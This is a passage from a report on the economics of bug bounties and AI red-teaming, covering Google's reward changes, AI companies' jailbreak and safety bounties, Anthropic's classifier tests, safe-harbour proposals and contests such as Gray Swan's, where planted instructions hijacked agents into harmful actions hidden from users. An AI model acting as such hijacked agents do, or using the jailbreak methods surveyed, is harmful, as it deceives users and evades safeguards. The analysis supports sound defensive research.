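|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

The figure for Tier 0 is very large, but it rests on only six bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. The jump and the change in slope were both statistically significant for Tier 0 bugs. Only the change in slope was significant for high-merit bugs, and neither was significant for severe bugs. It seems safe to say that the supply of Tier 0 bugs responded strongly, but not that it grows seven times as fast as the reward.

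Google also changed the categories in its reward table. The old top category covered applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account, while the new one covered Tier 0 domains and bugs with global impact. If reviewers then put reports in the top category more readily, part of the increase would come from relabelling. Relabelling can't explain the increase in high-merit reports, because reviewers marked merit separately.

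The elasticities probably differ so much because finders can choose which system to attack and how much work to put into a report, but not how severe a fault will turn out to be. The researchers suggest that finders were already catching most of the easy bugs they could, and had more capacity left for difficult ones. The share of bugs from Tier 2, the ordinary Google applications, fell by about half, so some effort seems to have moved from there to higher tiers.

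Google's average monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. The share spent on Tier 0 bugs, which affect Google's most sensitive systems, rose from about 5% to more than a quarter. A company may reasonably pay that much for faults in such systems, though it would have been poor value if Google had only wanted to find more bugs.

#### Who found the extra bugs

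People who had reported to the programme before the reward increase were a main source of the additional high-value bugs. They found fewer bugs overall than before, though some decline is normal as people leave. Newcomers accounted for much of the growth in the total, but most of them never found a real bug. The increase attracted a small number of very productive newcomers rather than a general rush of new people.

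The researchers think two types of people find bugs. Professionals depend on the income and move to where the pay is better. Others come across a bug while using a product and report it if the reward makes writing it up worthwhile. Raising the reward beyond that point has little effect on the second type.

#### How far to trust the result

The comparison programmes are a weak control. Their posted rewards stayed the same, yet their average payment per bug rose 76%, so average payments can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the reward table. In October 2024, Google moved its cloud products, which had supplied about 40% of the bugs, into a separate programme. When the researchers removed cloud bugs from the whole period, the increase in the total number of bugs disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. The researchers also had no measure of how many bugs there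 were to find, and that number changes whenever Google changes its software.

The counts also extend to September 2025. The total kept growing, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year, possibly because people had already found the easier ones. By then the cause of changes in the counts was hard to identify, because AI tools for finding bugs had spread, other companies including OpenAI had raised their rewards, and Google had added AI products to one of the comparison programmes. Those products accounted for most of the additional high-merit bugs in the comparison programmes.

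### New finders and returning ones

Sridhar and Ng found that bounty size has little effect on the total number of reports. They analysed more than 3,800 monthly records of HackerOne programmes from August 2014 to January 2020 and estimated that the elasticity of reports with respect to bounty size was 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme. By their estimates, a company that typically receives four valid reports a month would receive about half a report more if it doubled its average bounty.

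They think this estimate is probably too low, because they could not control for severity. Severe faults earn larger bounties but are harder to find. A month with a high average bounty may therefore have only a few difficult finds, which hides some of the effect of paying more. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners cared least about bounty size and that the best finders, who have other options, cared more.

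Google's elasticity for all bugs, 0.21, is almost the same as the HackerOne estimate. The Google data also show that elasticity can be much higher for the bugs a company most wants, even when the overall figure is low. Large rewards can therefore be worth the money for an operator worried about one specific kind of failure.

Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that doubling the number of finders was associated with slightly more than twice as many bugs. But an individual's prospects within one programme declined quickly. The researchers multiplied the chance of reaching a given number of finds by the money earned up to that point. By their formula, the result at the tenth bug is only about a third of the result at the first. For someone who works across many programmes, it is about one and a half times the result at the first. Finders therefore have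 good reason to switch programmes, and the researchers advise companies to recruit people who haven't tried yet rather than work harder to keep those who have done well.

Google's experience supports this advice for finding more bugs, but much less for finding valuable ones, many of which came from veterans. Maillart's data also don't show whether a finder ran out of ideas or left for a better offer, and those who left for a better offer might return for more money. An operator probably needs newcomers for variety and some experienced people for the hard targets.

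Discoveries also slow as programmes age. Based on Maillart's data, the rate of discovery ten months after launch would be about 40% of the rate after one month. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.6 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing attention to major software updates and raising rewards temporarily. This would suit AI safeguards well, because updates can degrade them.

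Maillart and colleagues found that new programmes take finders away from old ones. Sridhar and Ng, who also had data on private programmes, found no statistically significant effect, but warned that skilled people might become scarce as bounties multiplied. People with the skills to test AI safeguards may already be scarce, especially in biology, where a finder needs to know whether a dangerous answer is correct.

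### What carries over to AI safeguards

A reward table influences which faults people look for. An operator that pays most for a universal jailbreak in biology will probably get more work on biology, and perhaps less on everything else. This is fine if the operator has chosen the right target, but Oyama and colleagues cite evidence that the vulnerabilities attackers exploit differ systematically from those that bounty hunters report. A table with no payment for unexpected faults would also give people no reason to look for problems such as a filter that somebody forgot to connect.

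Deciding who was first is harder for jailbreaks than for software bugs. Two bug reports usually describe the same fault if one repair fixes both, but two jailbreaks may look completely different and exploit the same weakness, or look alike and need separate fixes. If finders can't predict how the adjudicator will treat such cases, they will assume a lower chance of payment, and the operator will have to offer more to get the same effort. Publishing examples of past decisions would be a cheaper way to get that effort.

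Finders may also keep succeeding for longer with AI systems than with ordinary software. A software repair normally removes the bug, which is one reason the easy finds run out, but blocking one jailbreak may leave many variants open. Each report would then be worth less to the operator unless it led to a general fix.

Non-disclosure agreements take away part of the reward, because a finder who may not discuss a jailbreak gets little public credit for it. Sridhar and Ng attribute finders' weak response to larger bounties on HackerOne largely to motives other than money, such as experience and reputation, and note that companies attract far more interest from finders once they start publishing reported faults. An AI company that insists on secrecy, which may be sensible for biological risks, should expect to pay more in cash.

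### When searching becomes cheap

Oyama and colleagues point out that the HackerOne and Bugcrowd data end in 2020 and 2021, before AI tools changed the work. The six months after Google's increase also predate the recent tools. Since then, some kinds of fault have become much less work to find. Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, later credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs in a single release. Independent finders use such tools too. Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) describes an automated system that had found more than 300 bugs in the Linux kernel and serious flaws in Chrome, and had earned over $100,000 in bounties.

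Under the inequality, a lower search cost makes smaller rewards worth pursuing. But rivals can use the tools too, and as more people search, each one's chance of being first falls. Suppose an AI tool halves the cost of the 40-hour search to $1,000, while competition halves the chance of payment from one in three to one in six. The finder still needs a reward of more than $60,000. The operator gets more searching for its money, but much of it may be people running similar tools and finding the same things.

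Even when searching is cheap, someone still has to pay for checking the results. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of a confirmed finding by dividing the total cost of generating and checking all the candidates by the number that turn out to be real. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 candidates at $1 each, a person paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each one, and 5% are real. Each real fault then costs $1,020, only $20 of which is for the tool. Finders who skip the checking pass that cost on to the operator, which is one reason operators receive so many worthless AI-written reports.

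Checking a reported jailbreak can take very little work or a great deal. A program can tell whether a model ran a forbidden command, but it takes an expert to tell whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work. An operator that won't trust an automated judge will still need that expert, whatever AI tools are available.

Google responded in 2026 by changing its prices again. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, it cut payouts for Chrome, raised them for Android, and gave priority to flaws that are harder for AI tools to find. The new maximum is $1.5 million for taking over a Pixel phone's security chip persistently and without any action by the user. The same attack without persistence earns half that, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*.

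An AI operator could follow the same policy by running the available attack tools on its own safeguards before each release and paying outsiders mainly for what the tools miss. It would have to repeat these tests often, because a method that only a few experts can use today may be built into widely available tools a few months later. The small rewards would still matter, because the operator may forget to test some systems, and an outsider with such a tool may be the first to try them.

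## Standing bounties that AI companies run on their own safeguards

AI companies offer larger rewards for software faults than for failures of the safeguards on a model's answers. OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for a software vulnerability and up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. Someone who gets ChatGPT to break one of its other content rules usually earns nothing. Google and Microsoft have similar priorities.

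### What the companies pay for

| Programme | Main faults covered | Jailbreaks | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Software vulnerabilities | Not covered | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account bans | Not covered | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Failures of the biology safeguards | Universal ones, with smaller awards for partial success | $50,000 |
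| Anthropic's programme on HackerOne | Failures of the safeguards against biological weapons | Universal ones | $35,000 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Hijacked AI products, leaked user data, model theft | Not covered | $20,000 to $30,000 |
| Microsoft's AI bounties | Security flaws in Copilot and in AI features of business software | Not covered if they affect only the attacker | $30,000 |

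OpenAI's security bounty, the oldest of its three, began in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*, 2025). In November 2026 it more than quadrupled the typical reward for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that most critical vulnerabilities earn up to $30,000 and only exceptional ones qualify for the $100,000 maximum. OpenAI also pays bonuses for high-quality reports and for repeated finds.

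The Safety Bug Bounty covers harm that doesn't involve a conventional software vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) opened it to the public on 25 March, mainly for faults in agents, models that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing or sending messages. Participants can earn money by showing that text planted by a stranger makes another person's agent leak private data. The technology journalist Tom Quinn puts the top payment at $7,500.

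OpenAI's announcement applies the rule that a fault must recur at least half the time only to hijacked agents. The full rules are looser. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes a passage in which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the result is serious and the finder can rule out a fluke. A strict 50% rule would exclude some serious attacks. For example, if 100,000 agents read a web page containing an attack that works 1% of the time, the attack would hijack about 1,000 of them.

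Google pays researchers for showing that a hijacked AI product can do harm, but not for the hijacking alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injections (planted instructions), jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but reports that Google does pay if such an attack makes its AI take a harmful action or reveal a user's data. The article gives the maximum as $20,000, so the $30,000 in the headline probably includes bonuses.

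Microsoft sets similar limits on what it pays for in Copilot, its AI assistant. It normally pays nothing for inaccurate answers, for getting Copilot to reveal its standing instructions, or for a planted instruction that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. In 2025 it paid between $250 and $5,000 for moderate flaws in Copilot and nothing for minor ones, according to eWeek. The $30,000 maximum is for critical flaws in the AI features of Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, two lines of business software, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft expands rewards for reporting AI vulnerabilities*.

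In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, compared seven AI companies. It found that Meta paid bounties only for privacy and security faults, such as ways to extract a model's training data. It found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. xAI has since directed people who find jailbreaks to a safety mailbox, while its HackerOne bounty covers product security.

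### Admission, access and test questions

A finder who wants to attack OpenAI's biology safeguards for a bounty first submits a short application with their name, affiliation and experience. Successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and message, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to be selective, because a successful finder obtains working answers to dangerous questions.

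Companies differ in what they let finders test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round covered the released model, but only in Codex Desktop, its desktop app for programming. If OpenAI had forgotten to connect the biology filter in ChatGPT, a finder who noticed could not have claimed the reward. Anthropic has often let finders attack safeguards before release. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a filter that the company had not yet deployed. Testing before release gives the company time to make repairs, but can't show whether the filter still works six months after release.

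Anthropic moved the participants to a continuing programme on Claude Opus 4 when that test ended in May 2025. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI likewise made its Bio Bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). From 28 July the programme covered only GPT-5.6, so it no longer paid people to attack the biology safeguards that anyone still using GPT-5.5 relied on. OpenAI said it would tell participating researchers about later changes in scope, so outsiders can't be sure which models the bounty covers.

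Once admitted, the finder receives a fixed set of questions that the model should refuse. In the GPT-5.5 round, a single prompt had to get the model to answer all five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The equivalent round for GPT-5 had ten questions on biology and chemistry. If a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on each question, and the chances are independent, it works on all five questions about 33% of the time and on all ten about 11% of the time. The smaller set is therefore easier to beat unless its questions are harder.

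OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI dropped that prize and decides at its discretion whether to reward partial successes. The $10,000 prize arguably matched the danger better than the main one, because a real attacker can use as many prompts as they like.

A fixed set of test questions makes success fairly easy to define, because the finder knows in advance what to demonstrate and need not argue about whether a topic is dangerous. But the company learns little about requests outside the set, and it could train its filter on the test questions without making it much better at handling other requests.

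### Submission and triage

Finders submit reports to OpenAI's safety bounty through Bugcrowd and to Anthropic's through HackerOne. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two forms with ten other ways of reporting AI faults. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, four of them required, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. A short form encourages people to report but may leave out what the company needs to reproduce the fault. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the product the finder used to reach it, and the finder's location. Of these details, most forms asked only for the model's name.

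OpenAI's safety and security teams triage reports together and may move a report from one bounty to the other. At Google, a single panel checks the reward tables for both abuse and security and awards the higher amount. Under either arrangement, finders don't lose money for choosing the wrong category. At OpenAI, though, the reward could depend heavily on which team ends up with the report, since the top safety reward is less than a tenth of the top security reward.

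Some grounds for rejection depend on facts that a finder can't check. For example, Microsoft normally pays nothing for a type of fault if it is already investigating a broad remedy. This makes sense for Microsoft, which doesn't need to buy the same information again, but finders may spend a week on a fault without knowing that it was ineligible from the start.

### Payment and repair

OpenAI promised the $25,000 in the GPT-5.5 round only to the first person with a true universal jailbreak. When it raised the rewards in its security bounty in November 2026, it applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up awards from the previous 30 days. Finders who expect it to do so again have less reason to hold back a fault until the next increase.

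The same bounty will now have temporary bonus funds for people who test newly launched features, much as Maillart and colleagues recommended.

Paying for a report doesn't guarantee a lasting repair. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a researcher who reported two working jailbreaks of Claude, both of which Anthropic marked as resolved. The researcher later tried one again with exactly the same prompts, found that it still worked, and said the company did not answer emails about it. This is one person's account, reported secondhand, so it may leave out Anthropic's side. But the test was simple, and an operator could run it automatically on every jailbreak it has marked as resolved.

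The jailbreak was called Inception. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had described a jailbreak of that name in April 2025. It is a public warning from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software faults. If the two jailbreaks are the same, Claude remained open to a published attack for more than a year.

### What Anthropic's tests found

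Anthropic has published more about its results than the other companies. Its main tests were of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what Claude answers. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, for up to $15,000 each. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody managed it. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic could not sensibly have sold it.

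Anthropic then built a version that refused only slightly more harmless requests than an unguarded Claude, and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons, and nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four entries did so in the last two days, but the company considered only one of them a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

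On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid both prizes and added $25,000 for the two successful entries that had not qualified for either. The $55,000 total comes to about $15 per hour of the participants' combined time, which is low pay for skilled work.

The two tests took similar amounts of time, but their different results don't prove that the newer filter was weaker. The public test had fewer questions and covered a single subject. Its automated grader also told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, feedback a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered alerts.

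The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the entries of two people who had stopped one level short. Without this review, a finder might have lost a prize because of a grading error.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes a stronger and more efficient successor to the original classifiers. Testers made 198,000 attempts in more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The announcement does not mention payments, so the result may not come from a bounty.

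Government testers have needed much less time on other systems. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute also broke the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer work by agents. By then it had developed a stronger method of attack. These results show that people with the right skills and tools could still break safeguards on leading models quickly, but they don't show that the biology filters failed, because CNAS does not give the subjects of the jailbreaks.

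OpenAI has disclosed much less about its bounty. In its July announcement, it did not say whether anyone had won the $25,000 before it doubled the reward.

### Faults that fall outside the bounties

According to the essay, OpenAI excludes forbidden content from its safety bounty on the grounds that such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". This reason has some merit, since blocking one wording often leaves many others that work. But the exclusion also means that no bounty covers most of what a company promises about its chatbot's answers.

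People who find such failures may go to the press instead. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard showed the news site Axios a simple prompt that made Grok produce sexual and violent images. The same jailbreak had already worked on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). A security firm gains customers from publicity, so Mindgard might have gone public even with a bounty available. An independent researcher would have had fewer ways to benefit from the same finding.

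One outside buyer, Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN, takes reports about any company's models. Its *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards and up to $15,000 for a way to extract a model's weights.

A jailbreak that isn't universal can still have serious consequences. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", but the administration took it much more seriously. CNAS recounts that the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and that Anthropic responded by cutting off public access. A bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology would have paid nothing for this one, because it concerned cyberattacks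 and was, by Anthropic's description, too narrow.

CNAS proposes that the government judge a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works for long tasks as well as single answers, how dangerous the resulting information is, and how many people could copy it. A company could base its rewards on the same four criteria. It would then pay more for a narrow jailbreak that unlocks a very dangerous ability than for a universal one that produces only rude jokes.

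### Why OpenAI's safety bounty has paid so little

When the essay's figures were collected, apparently in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports since July 2025. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI's separate security bounty had rewarded nearly 12 reports a month over its first three years. The essay gives robust systems as the most likely explanation for the small number of safety rewards, but also suggests that too few people know about the bounty, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money.

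The scope explains part of the difference, because the safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are probably the kind of failure that outsiders find most often. The six payments are therefore no evidence of how well ChatGPT resists jailbreaks, and the UK institute's results suggest that a bounty for jailbreaks would have paid out.

Poor publicity is another plausible explanation. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts in the summer of 2025 and found that many AI researchers did not know about existing ways to report faults, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI publicly announced its safety bounty only in March 2026, so most of the period the author counted came before the launch. An updated count would be more informative.

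The low rewards probably discouraged submissions. For the finder in the earlier example, who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, $250 covers only five hours of work, including failed attempts. Someone who can hijack an agent may also be able to find a software vulnerability, for which OpenAI pays far more.

The case that OpenAI's safeguards are robust is weaker. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI faults in about two years, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, so outsiders can evidently find such faults at a comparable company. The comparison is loose because Google's AI runs in many products and its rules differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents may still be unusually hard to hijack, but a few payments from a new, narrow and poorly paid bounty are little evidence of that.

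Outsiders have no way to check the suspicion that OpenAI rejects valid reports. The author wants companies to publish examples of reports they accepted and rejected, with the reasons, and also suggests a practice environment where people without credentials could prove their skill and earn admission to the private programmes. An automated grader could do much of the grading, and Anthropic's experience suggests this is feasible if people review the close cases.

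### Legal protection for uninvited testers

A bounty gives its participants permission to attack a company's safeguards, within its rules. Companies' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a company may close the account of someone who tests without that permission. It might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, or under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. It is unclear how far these laws apply to someone who only types prompts into a chatbot, and that uncertainty alone can deter a researcher without a lawyer.

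Before leading the work on FLARE-AI, Shayne Longpre led a proposal called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. The proposal calls for companies to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical one). Companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, so that they couldn't reserve the protection for friendly researchers. The technical promise matters as much as the legal one in practice, because a company can easily close an account, which ends the research immediately.

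A company's promise can't protect testers from every law. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the purpose, so a tester who gets an image generator to produce them may be committing an offence. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI, gave guidance on such material.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second proposal by Longpre and others, calls for three changes to how faults are handled once someone finds them: standard report forms, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, and a shared way to send reports to every company affected. Shared reporting would help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which the finder must otherwise report to each company separately.

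Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* include a legal safe harbour for participants, though Microsoft reserves the right to respond to anything on its networks that looks malicious. Anthropic accepts reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people come across on social media, which lets someone report an attack without having carried it out. OpenAI (2025) assigns public catalogue numbers to security vulnerabilities that outsiders report, so anyone can look them up, but jailbreaks normally don't qualify for a number.

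OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also helped develop FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one report into a standard file and can send it to several companies, databases and coordinating bodies. It lets finders remain anonymous, which only three of the 12 existing systems did, and Anthropic's was the only company channel among those three. Anonymity may suit an employee or a nervous tester, but a finder will normally have to give a name to collect a reward.

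## Red-team contests with prize money

A red-team contest has an opening date, a closing date and a fixed purse, and the organiser usually ranks the entrants. The sponsor knows in advance what the contest will cost, whereas a company with a standing bounty can't predict how many valid reports it will have to pay for. Entrants all attack the same targets during the same weeks, so the organiser can compare the targets. But someone who finds a failure after the contest closes earns nothing, and may save it for the next contest.

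### How organisers divide the purse

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, used several payout rules in a contest it ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Entrants tried to make AI agents misbehave in 44 scenarios, and earned a "break" for each combination of model and scenario in which they succeeded. According to Gray Swan (2025), the ten people with the most breaks shared $10,000, with $2,000 for first place and $500 for tenth. This was about 6% of the prize money. Other prizes went to people who found many breaks, were first to break a particular combination, reported harmless requests that a model refused, or got their first break. The person in fourth place earned the most money, $9,262.

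Prizes based on rank keep the leaders working but give little encouragement to people far behind. A prize for the first success on each target draws people to unbroken targets, but it also makes them hurry, as bounties do when they pay only the first reporter. Paying by the number of successes gives everyone a reason to continue, but the easiest way to get another success is often to reuse an attack that has already worked.

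The top five in Gray Swan's ranking each finished with 924 breaks, so speed decided their order. Since 924 is exactly 21 models times 44 scenarios, they had probably broken every model in every scenario that counted. The ranking also ignored severity. Getting an agent to disclose another patient's medical records counted as one break, the same as getting an agent to do somebody's homework against its instructions.

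In a Microsoft contest to hijack AI systems with planted instructions, teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few other teams solved (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge*, 2025). These bonuses rewarded difficulty without requiring the organiser to guess beforehand which levels would be hard. They didn't measure severity, because a level can be hard without being important. The prize money totalled only $10,000, but 621 people registered and made 370,724 submissions.

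A jury can take severity and novelty into account, but judging takes experts' time, and entrants can't be sure what the jury will favor. The number of prizes matters too. In an experiment on workplace ideas, *The Creativity Contest* found that splitting the same prize money into more prizes produced more ideas per participant, but the ideas were less novel and people put in less effort.

### When more entrants help

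As in a bounty, each extra entrant lowers everyone else's chance of winning, which weakens their reason to work hard. Some economists have therefore advised sponsors to admit as few as two competitors. Terwiesch and Xu (2008) argued in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* that these economists overlook what the sponsor of an innovation contest wants. A research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones, while a sales manager wants everyone to sell well.

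In their model, the quality of an entry depends on the entrant's expertise, effort and luck. They represent luck as a random draw from a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, so each doubling of the number of draws raises the expected best draw by the same amount, about 0.69 times a measure of the draws' spread. The gain from extra entrants can outweigh the loss of effort if luck matters a great deal, but the loss of effort is likely to be larger if luck hardly matters.

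If each of 100 entrants has a 1% chance of finding some unknown jailbreak, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%. With 500 entrants who each work less hard and have only a 0.5% chance, it rises to 92%. But if the task is so routine that each entrant has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one of ten entrants completes it is already 99.9%, and a larger crowd adds almost nothing.

In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tested the theory on 9,661 contests run by TopCoder, a programming platform. The contests covered 645 problems, and TopCoder often gave the same problem to groups of different sizes, which made the effect of size easier to isolate. Scores generally fell as the number of competitors rose, but the best score fell less than the others. Additional competitors lowered the best score on routine problems but raised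 it on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where it was hard to predict which approach would win.

*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an error in Terwiesch and Xu's theory and shows that some highly skilled people may work harder when more people enter a contest, because they then have to beat a stronger runner-up.

An open contest makes sense for finding an unknown way past a safeguard, because that search resembles the uncertain programming problems. Measuring how often a known jailbreak works is more routine, and an operator would probably do better to pay a few careful people for it. The programming results may not apply exactly to red-teaming, because a contestant can try an attack thousands of times and learn from each refusal, while the contest model assumes that people learn nothing between attempts.

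### The main AI contests

The table gives figures for four contests. The DEF CON figures come from the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. The figures for Gray Swan's two contests come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives the number of entrants in OpenAI's contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests.

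| Contest | Targets | Purse | Entrants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 8 chatbots | Three graphics processors worth $4,500 each | 2,244 | 6,384 entries submitted for judging | 2,702 |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, spring 2025 | 22 models | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 |
| OpenAI on Kaggle, August 2025 | 1 open-weight model | $500,000 | Over 5,900 | Not counted | 10 top submissions |
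| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 13 models | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

The DEF CON count of attempts leaves out those that contestants didn't submit, so the contest's success rate can't be compared with Gray Swan's.

The sponsors of the two Gray Swan contests paid about $2.80 and $4.60 per success. A success was one model misbehaving once in a simulation, and many successes had the same cause. Google paid about $11,500 for each additional bug after it raised its rewards, but each bug was a distinct fault in a working product.

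#### DEF CON 2023

Contestants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number or to describe an imaginary mountain range. They earned points for each entry that the judges accepted, and the three highest scorers won the graphics processors. The judges accepted 42% of entries. (The slides print 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

According to ITPro Today, the acceptance rate was 76% for entries showing faulty mathematics, 61% for invented geography, 45% for false statements about the law and only 20% for getting a chatbot to excuse human rights violations. Contestants submitted attempts they believed had succeeded, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail. Ordinary users could trigger many of the easiest failures by accident, for example by asking a question that contains a factual mistake, which the chatbot then builds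 on. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and helped organise the event, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps focus less on elaborate attacks and more on such cases.

The contest could not test what any particular company had promised. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reports that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with additional safety layers. The organisers hid the companies' names from contestants, and the conversations they later released don't identify the companies either, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a particular company, such as OpenAI or Google, fixed what people found. It took White House involvement to get the companies to participate, and Sven Cattell of AI Village told CyberScoop's *Fifty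 minutes to hack ChatGPT* that the agreements with them were "more constraining than I'd like".

#### Gray Swan's contests on agents

The 2025 contests moved from chatbots to agents that could appear to use tools to send messages, change files or buy things. Zou and colleagues found that instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, against 5.7% for requests typed directly into the chat. An automated judge assessed each entry first, and experts at the UK AI Security Institute handled appeals.

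Contestants broke all 22 models in the spring contest. Success rates per attempt ranged from 1.47% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Companies asked for seven of the models to be anonymous in the published ranking. All seven ranked between the eight models with the lowest rates and the four with the highest, which were named. A company could thus receive evidence against its safety claims without being publicly identified.

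In the late 2025 contest, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of this in its answer to the user. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Contestants broke Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and Claude in 13. The organisers gave each contestant a different set of false names for the models so that well-known models would not attract most of the attacks. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each. The large gap between Claude and Gemini is therefore probably real, but small differences between models may reflect who happened to attack which one.

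The rates are less informative than the ranking. Attackers saw the conversation up to the point where their text appeared and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which would rarely be true in real life. They also chose their own targets and could make unlimited attempts.

Gray Swan gave the sponsors attack data so they could test and improve later models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is biased towards the newer model, because the attacks included some that contestants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. Google may also have made the improvement before it had any data from the contest.

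#### OpenAI's contest on Kaggle

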